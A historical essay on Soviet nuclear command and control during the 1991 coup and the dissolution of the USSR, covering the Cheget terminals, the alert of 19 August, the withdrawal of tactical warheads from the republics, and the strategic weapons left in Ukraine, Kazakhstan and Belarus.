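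The accounts also differ on when Gorbachev regained control. Sokov says it was on 21 August, after his return to Moscow and about 73 hours after he had lost it. Counting from 16:32 on the 18th, 73 hours ended at about 17:30 on the 21st. But The Moscow Times puts his return to Moscow in the small hours of 22 August, which would make it more than 80 hours. The 73-hour figure also appears in the title of Stepankov's 2011 book, and it may measure how long the plotters isolated Gorbachev at Foros.

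### The other two terminals

Yazov and General Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the General Staff, had the other two Chegets. Yazov took part in the coup, but it is unclear whether Moiseyev supported it. Tsypkin counts him as a supporter. So did the Los Angeles Times' *Several Experts Say Coup Raised Scary Questions on Nuclear Controls* (1991), but the newspaper printed a correction the next day saying that nobody had established this. Gorbachev named Moiseyev defence minister on 22 August and said that he had not backed the plot. Within days Gorbachev had replaced him as minister, and Moiseyev was no longer chief of the General Staff either.

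Tsypkin finds no evidence that Yanayev ever received a terminal. The Emergency Committee announced that he had taken over the president's duties, but the military apparently never activated the reserve Cheget for him. Tsypkin suggests that the generals saw backing Yanayev as risky. His claim depended on the parliament, whose chairman, Anatoly Lukyanov, had refused to join the Committee. His hands shook at his press conference on 19 August, and he was drunk for much of the coup. Generals who gave him control of the nuclear forces could expect trouble from Gorbachev or Yeltsin if the coup failed. This explanation is plausible, but Tsypkin does not quote any general who gave these reasons.

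### Could the plotters have launched?

The Los Angeles Times reported that in September 1991 Gennady Pavlov told American senators that the plotters could not have fired long-range missiles at the United States even if they had wanted to. Three other men described different obstacles. Boldyrev testified that the whole command system was disabled once the president's terminal lost its connection. According to Tsypkin, Yarynich wrote that operators in Moscow deactivated Yazov's and Moiseyev's terminals after the president's went offline, and that Yanayev had no access to Kazbek. Moiseyev told the Italian newspaper *Corriere della Sera* soon after the coup that he had changed the codes and so made all three briefcases useless.

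These accounts can be reconciled. The operators worked for the General Staff, so they could have been acting on Moiseyev's orders, and Boldyrev was describing how the system was designed to behave. But Moiseyev was defending himself against the charge of supporting the coup, and Sokov does not believe his further claim, in the same interview, that he never used the system and put the "nuclear suitcase" in a safe place. Even if Moiseyev was telling the truth, his statement is only partly reassuring, because he said he had shut the politicians out and had complete control of the arsenal himself.

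Sokov reaches the opposite conclusion, that isolating Gorbachev gave the other two terminals "full functionality". In his description, the president's terminal has priority, and the other two normally let their holders confer and give advice. They can authorise a launch only if the president's terminal is silent for a long time after a preliminary order has put the system on a higher footing. Gorbachev's terminal went silent at 16:32 on 18 August, and nobody is known to have given a preliminary order before then. Sokov also lists raising the alert among the powers of the president's terminal. His premises therefore do not quite support his conclusion. He relies instead on the alert reported for 19 August, which he thinks Yazov or Moiseyev must have ordered through a Cheget. But the General Staff could raise the alert on its own authority and through other channels.

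Sokov is confident that the plotters could raise the alert and could have ordered retaliation if the warning system had reported an attack. He says it is unclear whether they could have launched without such a report. Maslyukov's statement that the General Staff could act without the president also concerned retaliation.

A first strike required both the supreme commander and the defence minister to order a false missile-attack signal. On paper, the Emergency Committee could give both orders, because Yazov was defence minister and Yanayev claimed to be acting president. But the officers at the central command post would have had to accept Yanayev's claim, and Moiseyev's staff and the service commanders would have had to cooperate. Yazov and Moiseyev stood at the top of the military chain, and Blair later wrote that the power to launch lay with them for three days, but neither man could have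 used it without many others.

Kramer saw no hint that anyone involved in the coup had considered using nuclear weapons, and he was almost certainly right about the plotters' intentions. He also thought the confusion had made any launch harder, even lawful retaliation.

A false alarm was a more realistic danger than a deliberate attack. If the early-warning system had reported American missiles on 19 or 20 August, Yazov and Moiseyev would have received the report, and the president could not have joined the call. Roald Sagdeyev, a former director of the Soviet space programme, told the Los Angeles Times he doubted the leadership could have assessed such an alarm accurately during the coup. Wolfgang Panofsky, an arms-control expert at Stanford, said in the same article that no country has safeguards against a top leadership that becomes desperate.

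### The commanders' pact

Besides Yazov and Moiseyev, the officers who mattered most for the strategic weapons were General Yuri Maksimov, who commanded the Strategic Rocket Forces, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, who commanded the air force, and Admiral Vladimir Chernavin, who commanded the navy. Blair told the senators that these three had "decided among themselves to disobey any launch orders" from the plotters. Pavlov added that each of the service chiefs had to approve an attack. Blair said he still found it "unsettling" that the crucial obstacle had been the opposition of individual military chiefs, the Los Angeles Times reported.

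This pact is now a standard part of the story, but it has few sources. Tsypkin attributes it to well-informed sources and says the three also meant to stop the plotters from switching the command system to manual operation. He cites Shaposhnikov's memoirs for the commanders' doubts about the coup. In 2011 R. W. Johnson wrote in the *London Review of Books* that Maksimov had made the pact and called him one of the unheralded heroes of the end of the Cold War, a passage the blog Vukutu reproduces. No document recording the agreement has come to light, and all these accounts may go back to the same few conversations.

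The commanders' own statements soon after the coup are less definite. Shaposhnikov described an agreement, but it was with Pavel Grachev, the commander of the airborne troops. They had promised each other not to carry out any order with irreparable consequences, even under threat of death. At the end of August an interviewer asked Maksimov what had happened to the strategic forces while the president was isolated. He replied that he did not know exactly what had become of the leaders' control equipment, that the safeguards ruled out a decision by one man, and that he had forbidden his officers to lend men or equipment to the Emergency Committee. He did not mention a pact, although it would have done him credit. He may not have wanted to boast that commanders of a nuclear force had agreed to disobey their minister. Blair had good contacts among Soviet officers and reported the pact within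 five weeks of the coup, so some understanding between the three commanders probably existed. Its terms and date are unknown.

The way commanders responded to other orders during the coup is a reason for caution about whether they would have refused to launch. *The Russian Military's Role in Politics* finds that almost all the top commanders did as the Emergency Committee told them. No general is known to have objected when Yazov ordered tanks into Moscow on 19 August, and Shaposhnikov later admitted that nobody at the meeting had wanted to ask questions. Grachev helped plan the state of emergency, then began talking to Yeltsin's side. The army baulked only at shooting. Yazov halted the troops on the night of 20 August, after his deputy reported on the size of the crowds around the Russian parliament. The next morning, with the coup collapsing, Shaposhnikov, Chernavin and Maksimov called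 for the troops to leave the city. The three clearly agreed by then, but that does not show that they had decided together two days earlier to refuse a launch order.

One of Maksimov's orders may be better evidence. On 28 August 1991 the *Chicago Tribune*, in a report that Vukutu reproduces, quoted Blair as saying that American intelligence had overheard Maksimov order his mobile SS-25 missiles back to base from the field. Blair took this as defiance, because it lowered the missiles' readiness and cut their links to the coup leaders. Johnson goes further and says that Maksimov knew American satellites would see the missiles go into their sheds.

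The recall order is consistent with the pact, but Maksimov may have only wanted to secure his weapons until the trouble was over. Missiles are easier to guard at a base than in a forest, and he said that he had strengthened the protection of his depots and launch positions. The recall also did not necessarily prevent the missiles from being fired. Blair himself wrote some years later that Russia kept mobile missiles in their garages ready to launch on warning.

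A refusal by the three might not have been enough to prevent a launch. Maksimov could have blocked even a remote launch if, as Lewis and Tertrais report, each service commander had to send his own code. But Yazov could have dismissed him, and the plotters might have found a replacement who would send the code. General Konstantin Kobets, who organised the defence of the Russian parliament, said afterwards that Maksimov's chief of staff had been delighted by the coup. A sudden dismissal would, however, have warned everybody else.

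In another chapter of the volume by Sokolski and Tertrais, Reid Pauly and Scott Sagan write that some officers who opposed the coup could countermand its leaders' orders to particular units, and they give Varennikov as the example. This is a mistake, because Varennikov supported the coup and was the general who told Kirillov at Foros that the lines were meant to be dead. Pauly and Sagan probably meant Shaposhnikov, but Sokov argues that Shaposhnikov could not stop the alert, which is evidence against their claim.

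### The alert of 19 August

Sokov writes that the Emergency Committee put the nuclear forces on higher alert on the morning of 19 August, when it announced that it had taken power. He says the alert lasted several hours and that the level came down around midday, though not all the way to normal.

Igor Kudrin, who had commanded a missile submarine, said in 2011 that all the strategic submarines of the Northern Fleet went on alert that day. For boats in port, this meant being ready to launch from the surface while tied up at the pier.

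Sokov's other witness was a navigator in a regiment of Su-24M aircraft, which could carry nuclear or conventional bombs, at a base near Khabarovsk in the Far East. According to him, the regiment went on high alert at 7 a.m. Moscow time, as the announcement was broadcast. For the first time he could remember, men from the 12th Main Directorate loaded nuclear weapons onto the aircraft, and the crews had to be ready to take off within an hour of an order. Each crew received two envelopes, one with arming codes and one with a target. A team from the depot would carry out the first step of arming before take-off, and the crew would complete it on the approach to the target. After an hour the regiment dropped to four hours' readiness.

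If this is true, it is the most alarming thing known to have happened during the coup. The custodians were supposed to release warheads only on the orders of the General Staff, so either someone there approved the release or the custodians acted without approval. The crews also had arming codes, which, according to most accounts of tactical weapons, stayed with higher authority until the decision to fire. Sokov concludes that the coup leaders could bypass Shaposhnikov, who opposed them and commanded the air force, including this regiment. He also says that nothing suggests the 12th Main Directorate questioned its orders.

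The navigator's and Kudrin's accounts are too weak to show that the Committee had put the entire arsenal on alert, as Sokov infers from them. Together they describe only one fleet and one regiment. The navigator's story is an anonymous post that appeared on a website in September 2011, and Kudrin spoke publicly only on the twentieth anniversary of the coup. Maksimov, whose forces held most of the strategic warheads, did not mention a general alert when he described those days.

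President Bush told reporters on 23 August that nobody had detected movements associated with a nuclear threat, *Stars and Stripes* reported. According to *Nuclear Codes and the Coup*, the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, heard no unusual radio traffic between the General Staff and the Strategic Rocket Forces.

These statements do not rule out what Sokov describes. The radio traffic concerned the rocket forces, while Sokov's witnesses served in the navy and the air force. Submarines at a pier look much the same from above whether or not they are on alert. Blair reports that the crews of docked Russian submarines had shown they could fire within 9 to 15 minutes of an order, so an alert may have changed little on board. Satellites could have missed bombs that hung under aircraft at one airfield for an hour. Bush also had good reason to sound calm in public.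 The American accounts also conflict with one another. The *Chicago Tribune* described Maksimov's order to the SS-25s, which American intelligence had supposedly overheard, as highly unusual.

The lack of a reaction weakens Sokov's explanation of the alert. He thinks the plotters wanted to warn the United States and NATO not to interfere, and to show that they would be tougher than Gorbachev. An alert can work as a warning or a show of toughness only if the other side notices and understands it. The armed forces may instead have raised their readiness because the government had declared an emergency. Some units probably did go on higher alert that morning. Whether live nuclear weapons were loaded onto aircraft is still unknown, and nobody has published an order or logbook that would settle the question.

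### Repairs

On 21 August, as Gorbachev was regaining power, his foreign minister, Alexander Bessmertnykh, said that the missiles' command structure "was not changed or modified in any way", according to the Los Angeles Times. On 2 September Senator Nunn met Gorbachev in Moscow and asked whether he was sure he had kept control of the nuclear weapons during the three-day coup. According to the Russian record of their talk, published by the National Security Archive, Gorbachev answered "Absolutely" and ruled out any loss of central control over them, but he also promised "additional measures" to improve the system.

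His answer was true in the sense that the General Staff had kept the weapons under central control. But Gorbachev was the supreme commander, and during the coup he could not have given the General Staff an order or stopped it from obeying anyone else's. Nunn was not reassured. He went home and began work on the American aid programme for securing and dismantling Soviet weapons, which Congress approved that autumn.

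The changes that followed were aimed at the KGB. Sokov points out that just three people, the KGB chairman, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, could take nuclear control from the president by colluding. The KGB chairman's part was the easiest to remove, because he had commanded both the president's bodyguards and his communications. In September 1991 a separate service that answered to the president began protecting the leaders. On 24 December Yeltsin set up a new agency, known by its Russian initials as FAPSI, to run government communications. A third body took over the underground bunkers built for the leadership, and the rest of the KGB was broken up.

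The division made it harder to share intelligence. A FAPSI employee told Sokov a few years later that the KGB's main successor sometimes received FAPSI's intelligence late or not at all. In 2003 President Vladimir Putin, a former KGB officer, gave that successor FAPSI's eavesdropping work. Tsypkin notes that control of the president's telephones went instead to the Federal Protection Service, which also guards him. This kept the main security service away from the president's lines, but put his bodyguards and communications back under one chief, as they had been under Kryuchkov.

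Neither Gorbachev nor Yeltsin is known to have changed the nuclear command system itself. The defence minister and the chief of the General Staff kept their terminals. In Russia the prime minister became next in line to the president but had no terminal, so he could not use his authority if the president disappeared. Alexei Arbatov, a Russian specialist on nuclear policy, later proposed giving him the chief of the General Staff's terminal, but Sokov reports that the government ignored the proposal.

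## The tactical weapons: Baku and the withdrawal to Russia

After the coup, Gorbachev and Yeltsin made changes to stop anyone from isolating a president again. These changes did not make warheads harder to carry off, a danger that mainly concerned tactical weapons. The army had begun to deal with that danger nineteen months before the coup, after violence in Baku, and it had removed these weapons from most of the republics before any foreign government paid for the work.

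Thieves would have had practical reasons to prefer a tactical weapon to a long-range missile's warhead, which sat on top of the missile in a guarded silo. The smallest Soviet nuclear device was probably a howitzer shell about 50 centimetres long and 15 across, according to a Russian expert cited in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Suitcase Nukes* (2002). Tactical weapons were also kept in far more places. Estimates of their number in 1991 run from Norris's 15,000 to Spring's upper limit of 17,000, and the army stored them in hundreds of depots. The oldest weapons had poor locks or none. Air-defence units kept their warheads close by, and these units protected cities, where the unrest was.

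### Baku, January 1990

Anti-Armenian riots broke out in Baku on 13 January 1990, and Soviet troops entered the city on 20 January. Opponents of Moscow had gathered in the Popular Front of Azerbaijan, a loose movement whose leaders did not control all their followers. The journalists Leslie and Andrew Cockburn reported that Nimet Panakhov, a radical nationalist, promised at a rally that month to take control of Soviet nuclear weapons. Sokov, who cites them, describes three incidents, each from a different source.

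Mikhail Khodarenok, a Russian military journalist, wrote in 2004 that nationalists had attacked a mobile unit near Baku that looked after warheads for the Air Defence Forces. They captured its commander and exchanged fire with his men, but failed to take the weapons. He wrote that the unit held out only because it had received orders in advance to dig trenches. Nobody has independently confirmed this account, published fourteen years after the event. If the detail about the trenches is right, someone in the chain of command had expected an attack.

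An anonymous participant told Sokov that at least three Tu-22M3 bombers had come to an airfield near Baku to take warheads to Russia. As they prepared to leave, a crowd, mostly women, children and old men, broke through the perimeter and stood on the runway. The airmen then heard that trucks or buses full of armed men were on their way, and they were certain that somebody meant to seize the weapons. The captain of the leading bomber ordered his gunner to fire the aircraft's cannon into the concrete, starting close to the aircraft and moving towards the crowd. People scattered, and the bombers took off one after another.

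This is the best supported of the three stories because Sokov's second source belonged to a different agency. The Tu-22M3 carries its cannon in the tail, so either the crowd must have been behind the aircraft or the pilot must have turned it round, but the witness did not explain which. The crowd's aim is also uncertain. In the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' version, the Popular Front was trying to prevent the removal of the weapons, which is different from trying to steal them. The armed men never arrived, and nobody has established who they were.

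The Cockburns also reported a failed 24-hour assault on a naval base at Zuh, where they said the navy stored nuclear torpedoes. Sokov doubts that any nuclear torpedoes were there, because the navy had no major enemy in the Caspian Sea and most sources mention only air force and air defence weapons. He also thinks that Khodarenok and the Cockburns may have been describing the same fight.

Officials contradicted one another within weeks, in statements that Handler collected. In February 1990 William Webster, the CIA director, said that Moscow had sent extra troops to protect a storage site, and an unnamed American intelligence official told *The Washington Times* that "armed dissidents almost captured a nuclear weapon". In March the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, replied that as far as he knew the extremists had made no such attempt and could not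 have succeeded, though he thought the weapons were part of the reason for sending troops to Baku. Handler concludes that the attackers may have targeted some other military site. The evidence for a serious threat to the weapons is fairly good, but no witness has described an attacker getting hold of a warhead.

Ethnic selection was one protection against guards helping outsiders reach the weapons. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies found that the custodial troops were, with few exceptions, Slavs, and that recruiters usually avoided people from the Caucasus and Central Asia. Few of the men guarding warheads near Baku would therefore have had relatives in the crowd.

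### Clearing the other republics

The custodians had already started moving warheads out of Eastern Europe. In 1979 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union had 23 storage sites there, with room for 2,070 to 3,970 tactical warheads. Handler estimated that the removal took about four years. The last weapons left Czechoslovakia in March 1990, Poland in the first half of 1990, Hungary that summer, and East Germany in June or July 1991. Those countries were becoming independent too, but their governments had negotiated timetables for the Soviet army to leave, and nobody attacked the depots.

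The army did not announce its withdrawals inside the Soviet Union. The one that Sokov traces to the fright in Baku lasted through 1990 and probably into early 1991. Most of the warheads went to central depots, which had stronger defences and more staff than the depots beside military units. Blair told a committee of the House of Representatives in July 1991 that the removal from the restive republics had reportedly begun in 1990 and was "more or less completed during the Gulf War period", which ended in February 1991. The Los Angeles Times (1991) printed his testimony during the coup. His dates agree with Sokov's, and he gave them before the coup, so hindsight did not influence them.

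The National Security Archive, however, reports that tactical weapons were still in 14 of the 15 republics in the autumn of 1991. This is hard to reconcile with Blair, and with De Andreis and Calogero, who counted ten republics at the time of the coup. In January 1992 American officials told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that the weapons had already left every republic except Russia, Ukraine and Belarus. The disagreement is therefore about whether the army cleared the last of the smaller republics before the coup or in the four months after it.

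### The pledges of September and October 1991

On 27 September 1991 Bush announced that the United States would give up most of its tactical weapons, and on 5 October Gorbachev responded with similar promises. Historians call the two statements the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. Because they were parallel promises rather than a treaty, neither government gained the right to inspect what the other did. Mark Skootsky's *An Annotated Chronology of Post-Soviet Nuclear Disarmament 1991-1994* (1995) summarises both presidents' promises.

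| Weapons | Bush | Gorbachev |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery shells and short-range missiles on land | Withdraw and destroy | Destroy, along with nuclear mines |
| Tactical weapons on surface ships, attack submarines and naval aircraft | Remove, destroy many and store the rest | Move to central storage and destroy some |
| Heavy bombers | Take off alert | Take off alert and store their weapons |
| Long-range missiles | Take off alert those that START would eliminate | Take 503 off alert |

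Sokov thinks Bush's main purpose was to help the Soviet leaders gather their weapons in Russia. The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* also links the offer to worry about the Kremlin's control of its arsenal. But some American officials wanted to give up the American weapons anyway. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When the Nuke Plan Changed*, General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, considered nuclear artillery shells a waste of money, and Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, had argued since the mid-1980s for a ban on ship-launched cruise missiles. The army and Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, had resisted Powell. By then, Soviet forces had withdrawn beyond the reach of most of these American weapons.

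The National Security Archive quotes Scowcroft's recollection that he saw a benefit in several republics controlling the strategic weapons, because it might reduce the size of an attack on the United States. Bush expected Gorbachev to lose power soon and wanted to act before then. Several of Bush's advisers already favoured an offer for other reasons, and the coup seems to have made it urgent.

In Moscow, Velikhov, who had played down the danger in Baku, now took the risk of losing control more seriously. In early October he and another scientist, Yuri Ryzhov, wrote to Gorbachev urging him to take the opportunity to bring the warheads back to Russia, because nobody could foresee what would happen in Ukraine or Kazakhstan. They feared that the republics might use the weapons to gain political influence, a different worry from theft.

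The National Security Archive argues that without the pledges, hundreds or thousands of warheads would have remained in more than a dozen republics when the Soviet Union ended. This overstates the pledges' effect if Blair and Sokov are right that the army had removed the warheads from most of those republics by the spring. The pledges mattered more in Ukraine and Belarus. Only Russia had plants that could dismantle warheads, so a promise to destroy artillery shells meant sending them there. The promise also let leaders of republics that were about to become independent describe the transfer as disarmament. On 21 December 1991, in Almaty, the leaders of Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan agreed to move all tactical weapons to Russia by 1 July 1992.

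### Ukraine's halt

According to the Arms Control Association's *The Lisbon Protocol At a Glance*, Kazakhstan's last tactical weapons left the country in January 1992. On 6 February Leonid Kravchuk, the president of Ukraine, said that about half of the 2,200 in his country had gone. On 23 February he ordered the transfers to stop, but the order became public only on 12 March.

Kravchuk's government said it had halted the shipments because Russia had not let Ukraine monitor the destruction of the weapons, as the December agreements required. Officials in Moscow suspected that Kravchuk was testing how Russia and the United States would react if Ukraine kept them. There is some evidence for both explanations. Two days after the halt became public, the acting defence minister of Belarus complained that he too had little information about where the weapons went or how Russia destroyed them, though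 Belarus is not reported to have stopped its own shipments. But Serhiy Holovaty, a Ukrainian member of parliament, had said in January that Ukraine would not give up its nuclear weapons "without something in return".

Some Ukrainian officials wanted to keep the tactical weapons for good. Skipalskiy, a former head of Ukrainian intelligence, told RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, that his service had prepared a report against the transfer and that he saw the head of the security service leave to take it to the president. The removal then paused for two weeks and resumed, and nobody told him why. He was speaking decades later, but he has no obvious reason to invent a report that the president overruled. The officers who studied in the autumn of 1991 whether Ukraine could deter Russia seem to have looked mainly at the strategic missiles, and Sokov found that apparently nobody seriously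 considered using the tactical weapons. This is surprising, because their shorter range would have made them better suited to use against a neighbour.

Russia and Ukraine settled the matter by agreeing on a procedure. Representatives of both countries were to authenticate every warhead and check its serial number against the 12th Main Directorate's logs in Moscow. Sokov and the Center for Nonproliferation Studies date the agreement to March, Skootsky to 16 April, and Russia in Global Affairs to 18 April. The Los Angeles Times' *Russia, Ukraine Sign Accord on Nuclear Arms Destruction* reported it in mid-April. The two countries probably signed it formally in April. Transfers may have restarted earlier under a draft, which would fit Skipalskiy's memory of a short pause. Otherwise, the custodians must have moved up to 1,100 warheads in about three weeks, some fifty a day, while checking every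 serial number.

Skootsky dates the last shipment of tactical weapons from Ukraine to 5 May 1992. The next day General Sergei Zelentsov of the 12th Main Directorate told reporters in Moscow that tactical weapons were now "located only on the territory of Russia". The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that Kravchuk, visiting Washington that day, again promised to move the last of them by 1 July. Either nobody had told him that the withdrawal was finished, or he was repeating the agreed deadline. Accounts that date the end of the withdrawal to July or mid-1992 probably rely on the deadline.

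Crews at air force bases in Ukraine began swearing allegiance to the new state in March, and the custodians of two warhead depots on such bases did the same in May. If the removal had run to the July deadline, some of the tactical warheads might have been in the custody of men who had sworn allegiance to Ukraine.

### Full depots and incomplete records

Speed and secrecy kept the warheads out of the reach of local movements, but also left the sites that received them overcrowded. Sokov writes that planners often chose a destination because it was near or had spare room. Gennady Novikov, who ran a security laboratory at Chelyabinsk-70, one of the two Soviet weapons design centres, complained in March 1992 that warheads were being moved from storage areas prepared for them to old sites "not designed to take additional warheads". Many travelled on trains poorly suited to carrying them. In late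 1996 General Igor Valynkin, then deputy head of the 12th Main Directorate, told a parliamentary committee that depots were still overloaded because the dismantling of old weapons had fallen behind. According to Sokov, the crowding ended only about fifteen years after the withdrawals.

Outside estimates of how many warheads moved differ. For Ukraine alone, Skootsky gives about 2,000 and the Federation of American Scientists about 3,000. They may be counting from different dates, which could explain part of the gap, since some warheads had left before independence. When newspapers reported in March 1992 that tactical warheads from Kazakhstan had reached Iran, Zelentsov denied that any were missing. No evidence has contradicted him, but apparently nobody checked the records against the actual weapons for another four years.

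### General Lebed's missing bombs

Lebed said in the autumn of 1997 that during his few months at Russia's Security Council he had heard that separatists in Chechnya had small nuclear devices. He had set up a commission under his assistant, Vladimir Denisov, to count the portable charges made for special forces. It found 48 out of 132, he said, which left 84 unaccounted for. He later changed the total several times and settled on between 100 and 500.

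Officials denied that such weapons existed, but some undermined the denial. A spokesman for the atomic energy ministry said that the Soviet Union had made "very small nuclear weapons", and another official said that the devices did not exist but would have been very expensive to maintain if they had. Alexei Yablokov, a leading Russian environmentalist, supported Lebed and put the total at 700. He said the devices had belonged to the KGB and so would not appear in the Defence Ministry's records. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies noticed that the Soviet stock of nuclear mines, an older and better-known weapon, was also 700, and suspected that Yablokov had confused the two. It also thought KGB custody unlikely, because any weapons missing from the ministry's records would have shown up in the factories' records.

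Several of the people involved had motives to distort the truth. Lebed was running for governor of a Siberian region, Yablokov was a long-standing opponent of the atomic ministry, and the ministries could be expected to deny everything. Lebed said that the story about Chechnya had turned out to be false. Denisov made a narrower claim than Lebed, his chief. He said his commission had accounted for the devices that were in Russia before the withdrawals but could not vouch for those that had been in other republics. Lebed's successors disbanded the commission before it had finished.

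The Center for Nonproliferation Studies judged it unlikely that any such device had been lost. Most republics had given up their weapons while the custodians were still disciplined, and in Ukraine, the most likely place to hide one, the two governments had checked serial numbers. Because Russia and Ukraine mistrusted each other, the withdrawal from Ukraine was better documented than the friendlier ones from Belarus and Kazakhstan. The researchers thought the risk was greatest inside Russia in the early 1990s, when thousands of warheads were travelling by rail and the staff were at their poorest.

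They also doubted that a stolen device would still work. Valynkin had said that small weapons needed new components every few months, so one stolen in 1992 would have missed about twenty services by 2002 and might have produced little or no nuclear explosion. An earlier publication by the same centre had reported that the charges lacked electronic locks, but by 2002 its researchers thought most had probably received locks during factory overhauls. Their evidence on both points was indirect.

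In 2004 Denisov announced that the inventory was complete and that the records matched the weapons. He did not say how he had accounted for the devices that Russia had dismantled. Sokov accepts the statement and offers a likely explanation for the scare. Before the agreement with Ukraine, custodians had sent warheads to whichever depot could take them without keeping careful records, so a device could be safe in a bunker but missing from the list. He credits Lebed with ordering the first attempt to match the weapons to the records.

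### What Western money paid for

The American aid programme began after most of the weapons had been moved. The law, sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, took effect on 12 December 1991 and let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million from its existing budget. By then the warheads had left Eastern Europe and nearly all the smaller republics, at Soviet expense. The last tactical weapons left Ukraine less than five months later, and Skootsky lists no delivery of American equipment in that time. In March 1992 Britain said it was ready to give Russia armoured vehicles and 250 containers for transporting dismantled warheads, which could have been of little use for the withdrawal itself.

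American military publicists later claimed much more. DVIDS, the Pentagon's media service, reported that Russian officials had moved more than 24,000 excess warheads to central storage "with U.S. help", including 3,300 from Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. The figure of 3,300 is close to the number of strategic warheads that left those three countries between 1992 and 1996, while the programme was running. But the total of 24,000 must include many tactical warheads that Soviet and Russian crews had moved before any help reached them.

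Sokov nevertheless calls Western assistance critical in Ukraine's case and says it made withdrawals safer and more orderly. The dates support his view for the strategic weapons, but for the tactical ones, money could have mattered in 1992 mainly as a promise to governments that, like Holovaty, wanted something in return.

Later aid addressed problems left by the rushed withdrawal. According to the Jamestown Foundation, General Maslin warned in 1995 that terrorists could seize weapons in transit, and the programme paid for safer transport as well as storage. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons in Russia* put total aid to the four countries at nearly $2 billion, including money for destroying launchers. It reported that General Eugene Habiger, the head of the American strategic forces, visited several Russian depots in 1997 and 1998 and had no major concerns afterwards. His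 hosts had presumably not shown him their worst sites. By 2002, a decade after the last train from Ukraine, the programme had supplied new fences and other equipment to only 47 per cent of the storage facilities.

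## The strategic weapons left in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus

After the last tactical warheads left Ukraine in May 1992, more than 3,000 strategic ones remained in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. Most were on missiles in silos, and the last did not reach Russia for another four years. There is no evidence that anyone tried to steal or fire one in that time. The danger was that the soldiers who looked after the weapons would come to disagree about whom they served, or that one of the new governments would decide to keep them.

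### Whose orders counted

An officer can use a launch code to confirm that an order comes from the proper office, but not that the person in that office is entitled to be there. The code is also no help if the office has ceased to exist. By the end of December 1991, the Soviet state was gone, along with the constitution its officers had served.

Sokov thinks the particular danger of a nuclear state's break-up is that, for a time, the people in charge of the weapons can choose their government, and rival governments have to compete for their loyalty. He thinks this period lasted at least six months in the Soviet case, from December 1991 to the agreement that the four nuclear successor states signed with the United States in May 1992. He thinks the best remedy, and perhaps the only one, is to gather all the weapons on the territory of one future government, so that their custodians pass directly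 from the old state to the new one.

Russia came close to meeting that condition. It already had most of the warheads and the General Staff. In October 1991 Yeltsin had approved a paper by a group of experts that proposed moving every nuclear weapon to Russia, from Belarus and Ukraine in 1993 and from Kazakhstan in 1996. Russia was then still a republic of the Soviet Union, and Gorbachev was responsible for the weapons.

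### Four presidents and one terminal

On 25 December 1991, after his farewell speech, Gorbachev ceded his Cheget terminal and the authority that went with it to Yeltsin. The General Staff kept the codes that unlocked the weapons, although Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who later took part in the negotiations over Ukraine's weapons, describes the handover as a transfer of the launch codes in *The Trilateral Process* (2011). The officers at the central command post and the weapons' custodians kept the same superiors, and nobody in Russia seriously disputed Yeltsin's right to give them orders.

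On 21 December, in Almaty, the leaders of eleven republics promised to keep the strategic forces under joint command and nuclear weapons under single control. On 30 December, in Minsk, five days after Yeltsin received the terminal, they agreed that the Russian president would decide on any use of the weapons in agreement with the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, and after consulting the rest of the Commonwealth.

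The four presidents had a special conference telephone on which the leaders of Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus could object to a launch, but according to Sokov they could not have stopped Yeltsin from launching, even from their own territory. Blair came to the same conclusion in the autumn of 1992. Yeltsin had promised to get the others' permission, but Russia physically controlled the launch. Soviet engineers had designed Kazbek for one head of state and his two most senior military men, and there is no evidence that anyone rebuilt it to require the consent of four governments.

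This arrangement was worse at preventing a launch than the one the leaders had promised, because one president could act without the other three. But it was better at keeping command in one place, because a system that really needed four presidents would have required four sets of codes or keys, giving each of the new states part of the means to launch.

### The Commonwealth joint command

The leaders put the strategic forces under a new Commonwealth joint command led by Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, who had become the last Soviet defence minister after the coup. The command also took in the conventional forces that no republic had yet claimed. On nuclear weapons it was supposed to report to four heads of state, but Sokov concludes that in practice it reported to nobody.

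Shaposhnikov and his chief of staff also inherited the other two Cheget terminals. Sokov believes they could have gained full control of the weapons if Yeltsin's terminal had stopped working. His view depends on his disputed interpretation of how the terminals worked during the coup.

The command also began to behave like a government. It drafted the Commonwealth's military agreements and sent them to the member governments only days before each meeting, too late for anyone to study them. More and more of the drafts had a space for Shaposhnikov's signature beside those of the presidents. In the summer of 1992 he tried to become a voting member of the Collective Security Council, whose other members were all heads of state or government.

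The officers' assemblies had been a trade union, but they did not return to that role after the stormy conference of January 1992. Shaposhnikov's subordinate Stoliarov, a former KGB officer, supervised them, and the joint command paid for their coordinating committee. Just before the Commonwealth's leaders met in February, a spokesman for the committee said that the military would take matters into its own hands if the leaders ignored its demands. That month Shaposhnikov agreed that unit commanders should chair the assemblies. Sokov regards this arrangement as a second chain of command alongside the official one.

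He is right that no civilian was firmly in charge of the joint command for several months, but he gives no instance of its officers using nuclear weapons to press a demand. Their main aim was to preserve a single army, so they had little reason to hand its missiles to any one republic.

Yeltsin gave up on the joint command once he saw that it would not keep the Soviet forces together for him. In March 1992 he established separate Russian armed forces, and officials who answered only to him took charge of all the Chegets. A Russian defence ministry followed in May, and by the end of the year it had curbed the officers' political activity. The joint command survived on paper until 15 June 1993, when Shaposhnikov resigned. According to *With Courage and Persistence* (Harahan, 2014), an official American history of the aid programme, the Russian defence minister, Pavel Grachev, then refused to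 name a successor or to accept one from another state. Day-to-day command of the missiles still outside Russia passed openly to the Russian General Staff.

### The weapons in the three states

| State | Long-range missiles | Heavy bombers | Joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Last warheads left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 130 SS-19 (six warheads each), 46 SS-24 (ten each) | 19 Tu-160, 25 Tu-95 | December 1994 | June 1996 |
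| Kazakhstan | 104 SS-18 (up to ten each) | 40 Tu-95 | February 1994 | 1995 |
| Belarus | 81 SS-25 (one each) | None | 1993 | 1996 |

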